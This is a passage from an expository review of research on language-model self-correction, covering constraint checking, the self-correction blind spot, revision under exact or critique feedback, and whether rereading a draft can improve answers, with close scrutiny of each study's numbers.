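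### When the request states the standard

Many requests for free-form text state some of their requirements. For *LLM Self-Correction with DECRIM* (2024), Ferraz, Mehta and colleagues collected such requests from real conversations with AI assistants. One asked for a funny, mean Twitter post with a holiday theme and no hashtags. All four models shown, including GPT-4, added hashtags. GPT-4 broke at least one requirement in more than 21% of the collected requests.

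DeCRIM, short for "decompose, critique and refine", splits a request into a list of requirements. A critic checks the response against the list and names any requirement it fails, and the writer then revises the response. This cycle repeats until the critic approves the response or the cycle reaches its limit. Ferraz and colleagues tested DeCRIM with Mistral 7B, a small open model, on their own collection and on IFEval, a benchmark of artificial instructions such as length limits.

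| List and critic | Improvement on real requests | Improvement on IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic list, weak feedback | 4.8% | 1.2% |
| Perfect list, weak feedback | 7.3% | 8.0% |
| Stronger feedback | 22.0% | 33.8% |

Here the quality of the critic mattered more than the quality of the list. A perfect list raised the improvement on real requests by 2.5 points, and stronger feedback raised it by nearly 15 more. This is almost the reverse of the medical results, probably because the tasks differ. Here the request itself states requirements such as "no hashtags", so the model can easily list them, but it still has to notice when its own post contains a hashtag.

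Critics can look more reliable than they are when most responses are correct. Ferraz and colleagues tested model judges on 982 pairs of a requirement and a response. The response satisfied the requirement in 81.4% of the pairs, so a critic that approved everything would be right that often without finding a single fault. The researchers therefore also scored the judges on how well they identified broken requirements. GPT-4-Turbo did well enough to replace human reviewers at lower cost, but the open models fell well short, even after Mistral was trained on GPT-4-Turbo's reasoning.

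These models are old, and current ones are much better at following simple instructions, but the distinction between the two problems is still useful. Better checking can improve the result when a request spells out its requirements, but a more careful critic may check the wrong things if the requirements are unstated.

### Correcting an error without reporting it

In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) tested whether a model must detect an error before it can correct it, using three models and 500 of the harder problems from GSM8K, a school arithmetic benchmark. Li collected each model's wrong solutions, then asked the model in one test whether each solution was correct and told it in another to check its steps and fix any errors.

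| Model | Wrong solutions | Called incorrect | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 168 | 81.5% | 26.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148 | 10.1% | 29.1% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 30 | 56.7% | 16.7% |

Claude called only 15 of its wrong solutions incorrect but corrected 43, so it corrected at least 28 that it had approved in the other test. A model can evidently correct an error without first reporting it. The simplest explanation is that it solves the problem again and gets a different answer. The prompts may also have contributed, because the detection prompt required a verdict before the explanation, whereas the correction prompt let the model work through the steps before answering. Claude might have noticed more errors if it had given its verdict last.

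GPT-3.5 could often report an error without being able to correct it. It called 137 of its wrong solutions incorrect but corrected only 45, leaving at least 92 reported errors unfixed. Li tested detection only on wrong solutions, so a model that called every solution incorrect would score 100%. Without knowing how often GPT-3.5 also called right solutions incorrect, we can't judge how well it could tell right solutions from wrong ones.

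So a model doesn't have to report a fault before it can improve its answer to a problem that it can solve again. This is less reassuring for free-form work. A second attempt at an arithmetic problem can reach the right answer by another route, but if the model has no information about what the grader wants, a second essay will probably have the same gap as the first. And if the model can't identify the better version, the user may not know which one to keep.

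DeepSeek, the most accurate model, solved 94% of the problems on its first attempt but corrected a smaller share of its errors than the two weaker models. Li calls this the "accuracy-correction paradox" and suggests that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors, such as misunderstanding a problem rather than miscalculating. That is plausible, but the result also fits a simpler explanation, which is that the problems a strong model gets wrong are mostly hard ones, so a second attempt is less likely to succeed.

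There is little evidence for either account. DeepSeek corrected 5 of its 30 errors, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 6% to 35%, which includes the rates of both other models. The models also classified their own errors, but apparently not all of them. Li reports that 44% of DeepSeek's errors were misunderstandings, 33% were faulty logic and 22% were miscalculations, percentages that are possible with nine errors but not with 30.

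Asking the models to locate their errors first gave mixed results. With these self-generated hints, GPT-3.5's correction rate fell from 26.8% to 15.5% and Claude's from 29.1% to 12.8%. The paper's text reports that the hints hurt all three models, but its table shows DeepSeek's corrections rising from 5 to 8. For the weaker models at least, misidentifying the faulty step may have been worse than identifying none, because it drew their attention away from the real error.

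### The same error in someone else's text

Sometimes a model knows enough to recognise an error but doesn't use that knowledge on its own text. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested this by placing the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply. For example, when the question was the sum of 1 and 1, a model corrected a user who suggested 3, but when its own reply already said the answer was 3, it ended the reply without correcting it.

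Tsui measured the difference as a "blind spot":

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in its own reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

A model that reaches the right answer in 80% of cases when the error is the user's, but in 28% when the error is its own, has a blind spot of 65%, the relative drop between the two rates. Across 14 open models without special training in reasoning, the blind spot averaged 64.5% on errors in anything from trivial sums to long mathematical solutions. Tsui found a similar average, 62.8%, on logic and object-tracking problems. The closed model Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4%.

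Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-14B reached the right answer in 11.7% of cases without the added word and 86.8% with it. The word contains no information about the error, so the model must already have been able to correct it.

Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. In common collections of example conversations, the typical reply contains no words that might introduce a correction, such as "wait" or "however". In two large collections of reasoning examples, the typical reply contains 30 to 170 of these words. Training a small Llama model on 5,306 reasoning examples reduced its blind spot by 76.0%, even though more than 98% of the examples were not about mathematics. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, and some were slightly better at correcting their own errors than the user's.

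The 64.5% figure comes from errors that Tsui inserted, many of which the models would never have made, so it doesn't measure how often models miss errors they could catch in ordinary use. When Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Tsui treats this as a lower bound on the share of these errors that the models had the knowledge to catch. Some of those successes may have been luck, since the model was getting another attempt at the problem.

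The experiment also differs from a reflection loop in that nobody asked the model to review errors in its own reply. The model started a new reply only when the error was in the user's message. Tsui acknowledges that the design therefore cannot separate the effect of who made the error from the effect of starting a new turn. A reflection loop always starts a new turn, so it may already avoid part of the blind spot.

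*Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) starts from Tsui's result and looks for a mathematical reason why producing a text would make a model less able to detect errors in it. A simple precaution when using a self-critique loop is to paste the draft into a new conversation and present it as another person's work. This may help a model notice an arithmetic slip it would otherwise miss, but it gives the model no information about which legal issue the grader expected the essay to discuss.

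## Repairing a fault that has been pointed out

Giving a model a correct list of its faults tests how well it can revise, separately from how well it can find faults. In RefineBench, several models revised well once they knew which checklist items they had failed, but a language model did the judging. If a program checks the text instead, mistaken or incomplete feedback can't explain a failed revision.

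### When a program lists every violation

*Exact Feedback Is Not Control* reports such a test with 19 models. Each model writes a text under explicit rules, a program lists every rule the draft breaks, and the model revises. This continues until the text passes or the model has made eight revisions. There are 480 tasks in each of three families:

- Length tasks set an exact word count, from 10 to 500 words, and three to five words or phrases that the text must contain.
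- Wording tasks require certain words, in some cases at a given position or at the end of a given sentence.
- Sentence tasks fix the number of sentences and either forbid certain words or limit the length of each sentence.

To see how the loop works, suppose the target is 120 words and the first draft has 110. The program gives both numbers and asks for 10 more words. Let d be the draft's word count minus the target, here −10. The requested change is −d, or +10. If the actual change is a, the next draft's error is d + a. A run might go like this:

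| Draft | Words | Requested change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 110 | +10 | +6 |
| Second | 116 | +4 | +7 |
| Third | 123 | −3 | −3 |
| Fourth | 120 | None | – |

The fourth draft passes if it still contains the required phrases. One edit was too small and the next too large, but each reduced the error.

The models differed enormously in how often they got there. These are some of the results:

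| Model | Length, first draft | Length, final | Wording, final | Sentences, final | Average of final scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.2% | 99.6% | 99.8% | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.3% | 99.0% | 98.8% | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.7% | 96.2% | 82.3% | 99.8% | 92.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.5% | 79.4% | 50.8% | 97.3% | 75.8% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 2.9% | 43.0% | 65.4% | 98.5% | 69.0% |
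| Qwen3 32B | 0.8% | 30.0% | 40.2% | 97.9% | 56.0% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.2% | 1.5% | 24.2% | 26.5% | 17.4% |

Luck cannot explain the best results. GPT-5.6 Sol hit the exact length in 5.2% of its first drafts. Writing nine independent drafts per task and having the program pick out any that passed would have succeeded on at most 38% of the tasks. With one draft and up to eight revisions, the model succeeded on 99.6%. The same calculation for Qwen3 1.7B gives a maximum of about 1.9%, slightly above its actual 1.5%, so there is no sign that the exact feedback helped it. On the sentence tasks, eight rounds of feedback gave that model two more successes out of 480.

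The success rate of GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model, rose to 32.4% on length tasks after one revision and passed 95% only after four.

### Why weaker models get stuck

To rule out worse starting drafts as the reason some models do badly in this loop, the researchers had pairs of models revise the same drafts on 240 length tasks. Llama 3.1 8B still beat three models of similar or larger size by 42 to 77 percentage points. When both models revised GLM-4 9B's drafts, for instance, Llama succeeded on 85.4% of tasks and GLM-4 on 8.3%.

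Another experiment kept the drafts fixed and changed only the target length. When the requested change was anywhere from 10 fewer to 20 more words, Qwen3 30B-A3B's median change was zero. In the example above, it would typically have produced another draft of 110 words. Llama 3.1 8B changed the length in the right direction 90% of the time, but its base version, which has not been trained to follow instructions, did so only 31% of the time. Yet the base model's internal activity could be used to predict, with 90% accuracy, whether the draft was too long or too short. This is unsurprising, since the program's message includes that information, but it shows that a model can represent the problem correctly and still make the wrong edit.

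Depending on the family of rules, 79% to 90% of failing runs contained a draft identical to an earlier one, and 49% to 71% ended with the same text three times in a row. Some of this repetition comes from the set-up, because the smaller open models always picked the most probable next word.

Old drafts in the conversation may encourage the model to copy them. When a run on a length task got stuck, the researchers deleted the earlier drafts and messages but kept the current draft and the program's latest message. This made Llama's next draft 42 percentage points more likely to be new. But final success in these stuck runs rose only from 9 to 18 out of 83 for Llama and from 4 to 10 out of 120 for GLM-4. On some of the other tasks, deleting the history made repetition more likely.

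### Why a word count is an easy case

When a program can check the rules, the strongest models need little more than an accurate list of violations to correct their text. Someone who wants exactly 120 words should therefore use a word counter and have the model revise based on the count, rather than ask the model to check itself.

However, success here means only that a text has the right number of words and the required phrases, even if the added words are padding. The researchers did not measure the quality of the writing, and they do not extend their conclusions to subjective goals.

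Feedback about length also includes most of the information needed to fix the problem. "Add 10 words" gives the direction and size of the change, many different additions would work, and a second count shows whether the edit succeeded. A comment that an essay's conclusion does not follow from its evidence is harder to act on. The writer could add evidence, weaken the conclusion or abandon the argument, but any of these could damage paragraphs that were fine, and counting cannot confirm the repair. With matters of taste, even the complaint may change, since a reader who finds a letter too cold may find the warmer version insincere.

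A little direct evidence comes from open-ended writing. For *In-Place Feedback* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 15 people who had each written at least one academic paper corrected summaries of papers they already knew. The summaries were written by Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. Participants complained that when they sent corrections as chat messages, the model repeated mistakes they had corrected, changed parts they had not mentioned and undid edits they had already accepted. They preferred to edit the faulty passage themselves and have the model continue from there, but they rated a mixture of the two methods highest.

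This small study tested one model, far from the strongest available, and measured people's impressions. But the participants knew what was wrong and told the model, and it still didn't fix the problem reliably. In a companion experiment on logic grids, the feedback gave the correct value, as in "the name of House 1 is Eric, not Alice". Choi and colleagues found that small models kept over 90% of the entries they already had right, but became less likely to adopt corrections as the conversation grew longer.

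### Correct criticism that changes nothing

Models also fail to use good criticism on closed-ended tasks, where researchers can measure the failure more precisely. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave Llama and Claude models up to ten attempts at questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge. After each wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini wrote a critique with access to the right answer and, for some tasks, a full solution. It was told not to reveal the answer, and a filter masked the answer if it appeared in the critique anyway.

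Detailed critiques were much more useful than a bare statement that the answer was wrong. On problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, Llama 4 Maverick reached 46.7% with the bare statement and 73.3% with critiques. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, it reached 85.9% with the bare statement and 96.5% with critiques. GPQA questions have only four options, so a model that never repeated a rejected option would reach 100% by its fourth attempt. Maverick fell short of that, so it must have repeated some rejected answers.

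All the models levelled off below the score that Jiang and colleagues estimated they could reach by using all the feedback. On AIME, even the best fell 15 to 25 points short. Jiang and colleagues then used OpenAI's o4-mini to classify why Claude 3.7 failed on the questions it never solved. On four sets of questions, o4-mini attributed 63% to 100% of these failures to Claude not following the feedback, and most of the rest to flaws in the feedback. Human reviewers agreed with 96% of a sample of its labels.

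Jiang and colleagues call this resistance, but a model that cannot carry out a correction looks much like one that ignores it. In one task, the models had to multiply numbers under unfamiliar rules. None got above 20% after ten attempts, and lack of skill is at least as likely an explanation for that result as resistance.

Some of the criticism was also vaguer than its description as high-quality feedback suggests. When asked which crop began the Third Agricultural Revolution, Llama 4 Scout chose wheat and cited the plant breeder Norman Borlaug. The critique was that the answer had focused on one well-known crop and should look more closely at the historical timeline. It included no outright statement that wheat was wrong and no fact that pointed to another crop. Scout chose wheat again, with the same argument. Jiang and colleagues print this as an example of resistance, but a person given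 the same critique might also have kept their answer.

Confidence in the first answer, familiarity with the subject and the number of reasoning steps had little or no relation to whether a model fixed an error that had been pointed out, and different models kept failing on different questions. Scores rose when the model wrote 25 new answers and the researchers discarded any that matched an earlier wrong one, but scores stayed below the estimated ceiling.

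### Small models that have seen the answer

A model that can't use another model's explanation might do better with one in its own words. Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026) tested this in *More Yap Less Meaning* with eight models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. After a wrong answer, the model received its own reasoning and the right answer, and wrote a hint of one to three sentences that would have helped. The hint was not allowed to reveal the answer. The model then tried the question again with the hint.

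Accuracy rose by an average of 4.4 percentage points with the hint, and by 2.45 points when the hint was replaced with a notice that the previous answer was wrong. Igitkhanian and Arakelyan argue that a model that cannot explain its error when shown the correct answer is unlikely to do so without it. This inference is sensible for models this small, but Renze and Guven's GPT-4 gained far more from its own worked solutions, though these revealed more than a short hint does.

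The difference between 4.4 and 2.45 is weak evidence of how much the hints helped. With a hint, the model could reason before answering but was not told that its earlier answer was wrong, whereas with the notice it was told this but had to answer without reasoning first. Some questions were also yes-or-no questions about sport, where ruling out the first answer leaves only the correct one. The gains are averaged over all questions, including those the models got right at first, so they understate the share of wrong answers that the models corrected.

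Longer hints were associated with smaller gains, and many of them contained repeated fragments, irrelevant statements or invented continuations of the problem. This does not show that length itself reduced the gains, since a model that can't identify the error may write a hint that is both long and unhelpful. Igitkhanian and Arakelyan found the same pattern in 100 examples of similar difficulty, but they did not test whether shortening the bad hints helped.

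### Acting on a wrong diagnosis

An agent usually has no correct answer to check against when it explains a failure. If it stores a wrong explanation in memory, the error can affect every later attempt. *Honest Lying* (Dixit, Kamal and Oates, 2026) looked for such errors in old logs of GPT-3.5 agents using the Reflexion design on household tasks.

In 16 of the 50 tasks that the agents failed at least once, at least half of the notes after the first were near-copies of earlier ones. These tasks produced 121 notes, and according to Dixit and colleagues, none named the object the agent was supposed to handle. In one task, the agent had to cool a mug and put it in a coffee machine. All 14 notes were about a tomato and a microwave, although the agent received the correct task description at the start of every attempt.

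A similar pattern appeared in programming, where the agents had test results to work from. All nine notes for one exercise attributed the failure to the program not updating the upper and lower bounds of its search, and none identified the input that made it fail.

To test whether the notes did harm, Dixit and colleagues reran the 16 household tasks and wiped the agent's memory before each attempt. The agent immediately solved two tasks that had taken it seven and eight attempts with its notes. It failed the other 14 within ten attempts, so bad notes cannot be the only obstacle in those tasks.

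They then gave the agent evidence from the log instead of letting it diagnose the failure freely. A program picked out actions that the agent kept repeating or that had produced the response "Nothing happens", and the agent had to explain them. With this change, the agent solved three of the 16 tasks. The share of notes naming the right object rose from zero to 86%, but the new prompt almost guaranteed an increase by restating the task and asking for exact object names. A newer model, GPT-4o mini, named the right object in every note without this help but solved only two tasks.

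These results contain a serious inconsistency. Dixit and colleagues say that the original agents solved none of the 16 tasks within ten attempts, but their list of how many attempts each task took gives a number below ten for 12 of them. If the list is right, the agents solved most of the tasks while reading notes about the wrong object and did far worse with no notes, which would be odd. The researchers may have matched some of the old logs to the wrong tasks, which could also explain the count of exactly zero out of 121. The finding that agents repeat their diagnoses is therefore more secure than the finding that they mistook one task for another.

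### Why knowing that something failed is not enough

A model that gets only a failure flag must work out which part of its output caused the failure, what would have been acceptable instead, and how to change that part without spoiling the rest. If it picks the wrong part, the next attempt fails too and produces the same flag, so the model cannot tell whether its diagnosis was wrong or it carried out the right idea badly.

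In *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026) measured how much a diagnosis helps beyond another attempt alone. They used 13 open models as both students and teachers. A student had up to ten attempts at each problem and stopped once a checker accepted its answer. On olympiad mathematics, students averaged 43.9% when they retried without feedback, 48.6% with their own feedback, and 60.5% with feedback from the best teacher for each student. The teachers had no answer key. Choosing the best of 13 teachers after seeing the results inflates the last figure, but probably by only a few points.

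Self-written feedback looked more useful on grid puzzles, where it raised the average from 18.2% to 26.9%. But the model writing the feedback also received a description of how the answer differed from the right one. The model that simply tried again didn't get this description, so some of the gain may have come from the extra information.

A better diagnosis helps only if the model can act on it. Cupiał and colleagues found that the choice of student explained 77% to 97% of the variation in gains, while the choice of teacher explained only 1% to 12%. The same 13 models filled both roles, so the difference can't be explained by the students being a more varied group. This fits the large differences between models given identical messages about word counts.

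Training can make a model better at repairing faults that are pointed out to it. *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (2026) trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on conversations in which a teacher commented on its attempts at mathematics problems. This raised the model's score on language puzzles, attempted with a teacher's help, from 42% to 56%, although the training included no such puzzles. Ordinary training on single attempts left the score at about 42%. The improvement on programming problems was smaller, from 33.3% to 37.0%. A program can check the answers to all these tasks, so it remains unknown whether such training would help a model respond to the comment that its argument is weak.

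## Deciding whether to keep or change an answer

In ordinary use, a model must decide whether to keep or change its draft without external feedback on whether the draft failed. It can err by keeping a bad answer, which wastes the second pass, or by changing a good one, which makes the output worse. One argument is that rereading the draft cannot help with this decision.

### The argument that rereading adds nothing

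A model produces its first answer from the task, its parameters and random sampling, so rereading that answer gives it no new facts about the correct answer.

Let x be the task, y\* the right answer and ŷ the model's first answer. The entropy H(y\* | x) measures how much uncertainty about the right answer remains once the task is known. Since ŷ depends only on x and on random choices unrelated to y\*,

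H(y\* | x, ŷ) = H(y\* | x)

Seeing the first answer leaves the uncertainty unchanged because of the data processing inequality, the theorem that processing data cannot add information about anything else. Tao and colleagues use this argument to explain why revision fails.

The argument is strongest when the missing fact lies outside the prompt. Suppose a pupil says that 2² is 4. The pupil may know how to square numbers, or may think that the small 2 means "double". A model could write ten pages about this answer without learning which is true. *Probe Before You Preach* (2026) proves this for any reasoning that a fixed model generates from a question and a pupil's answer alone. Asking the pupil for 3² would distinguish the two explanations. The proof doesn't show whether longer reasoning makes a model overconfident, which experiments would have to test.

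Open-ended requests often lack facts in this way. The savings question in RubricBench, for example, omitted the interest rate. Rereading cannot supply the rate, but it might reveal that the rate is missing.

### What a reasoner with limited computation can learn

Entropy counts everything a reasoner could deduce with unlimited time as already known, so a Sudoku puzzle involves no uncertainty, because the clues fix the solution. The equation above still holds, but both sides are zero before anyone starts solving, so it can't show that further work is useless. For example, a solver who checks a finished row and finds two 3s has learned something useful.

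Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information for reasoners with limited means. Let V be the set of prediction methods available to a reasoner. H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average surprise that any of those methods can achieve when predicting Y from X, where surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true outcome. The usable information in X about Y is the reduction in surprise that X makes possible:

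I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | nothing) − H_V(Y | X)

An encrypted message and its plain text contain the same information in the ordinary sense, because unlimited computation could turn one into the other. But a reader who can't break the code gets almost no usable information from the encrypted version. Decrypting it creates usable information without adding any new facts. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives other examples of gains from computation alone. Mathematicians derive new results from axioms, and AlphaZero, a game-playing program, reached superhuman strength given only the rules.

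So unaided revision could still help despite the no-new-information argument, but any benefit must come from computation that the first pass didn't do, such as checking a finished solution. People also find mistakes when they reread their own work, even though they receive no new facts.

### When checking is easier than producing

Checking an answer can help if it is easier than producing one. An appendix to *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) offers the intuition that checking is easier for logical problems because it means testing an existing chain of deductions rather than finding a whole chain that fits together.

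Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured whether models have this advantage. A model answers each question 128 times and scores its own answers, and a filter keeps those with high scores. If J is the average accuracy,

gap = J(answers kept) − J(all answers)

Suppose 40% of all the answers to a question are right, but 46% of the answers kept based on the model's scores are right. The gap is 6 points, so the scores contain some information about which answers are right. Song and colleagues also define a relative gap, which divides the gap by the percentage of all answers that are wrong. Here it is 6/60, or 10%.

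They name three conditions for improvement. The answers must vary in quality, the scores must help identify the better ones, and, if the model then trains on the chosen answers, the training must reproduce their quality. A reflection loop involves no training, so only the first two conditions apply directly.

The smallest models had almost no gap in mathematics, even though they solved some of the problems. When the scoring method let the model reason first, the relative gap grew steadily with training compute. But when the checker stayed the same and the model writing the answers improved, the absolute gap shrank, because the remaining errors were harder to detect.

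A problem that is easy to check in theory may still be too hard for a given model to check. On small Sudoku puzzles, the largest Qwen-2 model solved 8.8% of the puzzles on average and 25.8% after filtering, while the three smaller versions gained nothing from filtering. The gains that Stav and colleagues found on SAT puzzles also required models that could do the check.

On trivia questions, the gap was below one point for every Qwen-2 model. Song and colleagues reason that checking a trivia answer requires the same knowledge as giving it. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) qualify this in *The Future of Facts*. They trained models on invented facts, such as the cure for a fictitious disease, and found that the models could recognise a correct fact before they could produce it. Further training usually closed the gap, so it mostly concerns half-learned facts. When a fact was later updated,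 the models gave the new answer but accepted both the old and new answers as correct, which would make them poor at finding outdated statements in a draft.

Davidson and colleagues supplied the answers to be checked, some right and some deliberately wrong, whereas the models in the trivia experiment had to choose among their own answers. If none of those answers was right, being able to recognise the right one would not have helped.

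Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, call this requirement coverage: the model must give good responses enough probability to begin with. If a good answer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing, eight attempts will include it less than 1% of the time. Their theory describes self-improvement as "sharpening", which means shifting a model towards the responses it scores most highly:

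chosen response ≈ the y that maximises r(y | x)

Here r is a score the model itself supplies. The simplest one they study is the logarithm of the probability the model gives the whole response. A model can miss its own most probable response because it writes one token at a time. Suppose it starts with "A" with probability 0.6 and with "B" with probability 0.4. If "A" has two equally likely continuations, each complete response starting with "A" has probability 0.3. If "B" has only one continuation, that response has probability 0.4, so picking the more probable first token misses the most probable response. Finding that response can be extremely hard in the worst case, but calculating the probability of a given response is easy.

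Sharpening improves answers only if the model's score is related to the quality of the answers. In tests with seven models and six tasks, picking the most probable of 50 responses often beat choosing the most probable token at each step. Audrey Huang and colleagues think such gains come from extracting "hidden knowledge" rather than creating it. This is the same reply to the data processing argument.

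A gap can exist in creative writing too. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026), two small Qwen models each wrote several stories per prompt, compared every pair and chose the story that won most often. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, as judge, preferred the chosen stories to single stories written without selection more than half the time, even with only two candidates. The advantage grew with the number of candidates and was larger for the larger model. This is evidence that a model can recognise its better stories, but only as judged by another model.

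All these experiments involve choosing among finished attempts. A positive gap suggests that a model could choose sensibly between a draft and its revision, but not that the revision will be better.

### People and models reconsider the same answers

Tao and colleagues compared the revisions of five models with those of people. In the first pass, each answered alone. In the second, they saw the task again with an earlier answer and a short explanation, and could keep or change the answer. There were three tasks:

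- Rate 908 film reviews from 1 to 10, with the goal of matching the actual rating.
- Match explanations to answers for 709 questions from *MalAlgoQA* (2024), a collection of school questions. The task is not to solve the problem but to pick which of four explanations leads to a given answer, which may be wrong.
- Answer 250 questions about the order of events, with a model judge marking the free-form replies.

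The people were crowdworkers in India with at least a high-school education, and the researchers aimed for five per item. For the ratings, the table gives the average squared error, so lower is better.

| Who revised | Film ratings, error | Mathematics, accuracy | Order of events, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 1.76 → 1.86 | 75.0% → 74.3% | 45.6% → 46.4% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.01 → 2.24 | 77.6% → 77.5% | 49.2% → 48.4% |
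| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.59 → 2.06 | 82.9% → 81.5% | 53.6% → 54.8% |
| GPT-4o | 1.76 → 2.02 | 80.1% → 78.7% | 52.8% → 52.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.79 → 1.94 | 94.8% → 95.3% | 53.6% → 52.0% |
| People, on average | 2.43 → 2.00 | 83.0% → 88.0% | 38.2% → 40.0% |

The models showed almost no improvement in mathematics, and their squared error on the ratings rose by 5% to 29%. Claude had the largest increase, with its typical error rising from 1.26 to 1.43 points. People improved on all three tasks. They revised less often than the models, and a larger share of their changes helped.

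The mathematics results are the fairest comparison because Claude and the average person started with almost the same score. After revising, the average person gained five points, while Claude lost more than one. On the ratings, people started further from the target, so they had more room to improve. Even then, their revised ratings were more accurate than the first attempt of just one model.

Some of the human gains may also have come from seeing another person's answer. In the study's figures on agreement between annotators, the second-pass answers include people's revisions of others' answers as well as their own, and the averages above may combine the two.

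Tao and colleagues also had each model answer everything afresh ten times, and compared the results with ten runs of revision. On the ratings, revision was worse than a fresh attempt for all five models. In mathematics, Claude did slightly worse with revision, and there was no reliable difference for the other four. The paper's table of tests contains one significant improvement, although its text reports none. On questions about the order of events, Claude scored 53.0% with fresh attempts and 54.8% with revision (p = 0.002), a difference that remains significant after correction for all 15 tests. The gain amounts to four or five questions out of 250, and repeated runs on the same questions can't show whether it would hold for different ones.

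An appendix tests two newer OpenAI models, but only on the mathematics task. After revision, GPT-5-mini's accuracy fell from 96.8% to 96.4% and GPT-5.2's from 84.2% to 83.1%, averaged over five runs. These small declines, about three and eight questions, support the finding that revision doesn't help on this task. The appendix doesn't test the newer models on the ratings, where the study found the clearest harm, so the evidence for that harm comes only from models released by early 2025.

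### Why noticing errors isn't enough

The models could partly tell wrong answers from right ones in mathematics, where they changed wrong answers 3 to 21 times as often as right ones, but they could hardly do so on the film ratings. Even the difference in mathematics may not be enough to raise the score.

Let a again be the share of answers that are right at first, c the chance of changing a right answer and w the chance of changing a wrong one. Let q be the chance that a changed wrong answer becomes right. To rescue more answers than it spoils, a model needs

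w / c > a / ((1 − a)q)

If 80% of a model's answers are right and a third of its changes to wrong answers succeed, it must be more than 12 times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one for revision to raise accuracy. If 95% are right, it must be more than 57 times as likely. More accurate models therefore need to be much more selective about which answers they change, because they have more right answers to lose.

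When Tao and colleagues told the models which answers were right, so the models didn't have to decide which to keep, scores were 1.1 to 7.4 points higher than with unaided revision. For the weaker models, much of this gain came from leaving right answers unchanged.

Yet the models corrected only 17% to 41% of the answers they were told were wrong, and two of the five clearly beat the 33% expected from guessing. Tao and colleagues suggest that telling a model its answer is wrong often fails to override a confident wrong belief. Changing only wrong answers would therefore have helped all five models, but would not have fixed most of their errors.

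### How much of the harm came from the prompt

The revision prompt invited disagreement by having the model agree or disagree with the earlier answer and adding that agreement was not required. When models were instead told to revise a rating only if they found a specific error, they made far fewer changes, and the harm shrank but didn't disappear.

This also casts doubt on the idea that drift towards the models' usual answers made the ratings worse. Claude's fresh ratings had an average squared error of 1.59, the same as its first ratings, while its revised ratings had an error of 2.05 in the repeated runs. If Claude had only drifted towards its usual rating for each review, its error should have stayed near 1.59. The direct evidence for drift comes from the mathematics task, where the models' second explanations became more similar to their average fresh explanation. Tao and colleagues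 acknowledge that other mechanisms could explain the ratings.

The prompt also described the earlier answer as "another annotator's", even when it was the model's own. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) show that such a label matters. They asked models which of two latitudes was right for a city, then let them change their answer, sometimes with advice attributed to another model.

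When Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, could see its own first answer and received no advice, it never changed that answer. Averaged over all kinds of advice, it changed 13.1% of its answers when it could see them and 32.5% when they were hidden. This difference disappeared when the researchers attributed the visible answer to another model. Simple copying can't explain why the model kept its visible answers, because on an easy task, when the researchers replaced its answer with a wrong one, it changed the wrong answer 74.5% of the time.

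The same model overreacted to opposing advice. When its first answer was hidden, such advice moved its confidence about 2.6 times as far as the adviser's stated accuracy justified. A model may therefore be too reluctant to change an answer labelled as its own and too quick to change it when someone objects. The prompt used by Tao and colleagues produced too many changes, but a reflection loop that presents the draft as the model's own work might produce too few. That possibility fits Tsui's finding that models correct an error more readily when it appears in the user's message.

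*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) compared five revision instructions while keeping the first answers fixed. The 11 models answered yes-or-no questions about short texts. Average accuracy fell under all five instructions, but least under the neutral one. More forceful instructions to switch answers added more changes from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

### What the information measure adds

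Tao and colleagues also report their results as "information gain". For the answer ŷₖ in pass k, they define it as

ΔI = I(y\*; ŷₖ | x, ŷₖ₋₁)

This is the mutual information between the right answer and the new one, given the task and the previous answer. Mutual information cannot be negative, yet the reported gains are mostly negative. Under the no-new-information argument, the mutual information would be exactly zero for every model, however well the model revised.

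What the researchers calculated is a change in cross-entropy, a measure of how much probability a model gives to the right answer:

ΔI = log₂ pₖ(y\*) − log₂ pₖ₋₁(y\*)

Tao and colleagues estimated each probability p from ten runs. If a model gives the right answer in six of ten first attempts and five of ten revisions, the result is −0.26 bits. For film ratings, they used half the logarithm of the ratio between the two squared errors, so Claude's 29% increase in squared error becomes about −0.18 bits. They acknowledge that this measure provides no evidence beyond the accuracies and errors.

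The negative results don't confirm the theory that rereading cannot help. That theory applies equally to people, but people improved. It also doesn't predict that rereading will make answers worse, because a model could ignore an uninformative first answer. In further tests of up to five passes, nearly all of the change came in the first pass, but answers tend to stop changing over repeated rounds even without critique.

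### Learning when to revise

If revision helps on some questions and harms on others, a system could try to predict which answers to revise. Zhang tested this with 29 open models on reading questions, school arithmetic and problems about cause and effect. Revising every answer lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 tests on reading, 10 of 28 on arithmetic and 9 of 26 on cause and effect.

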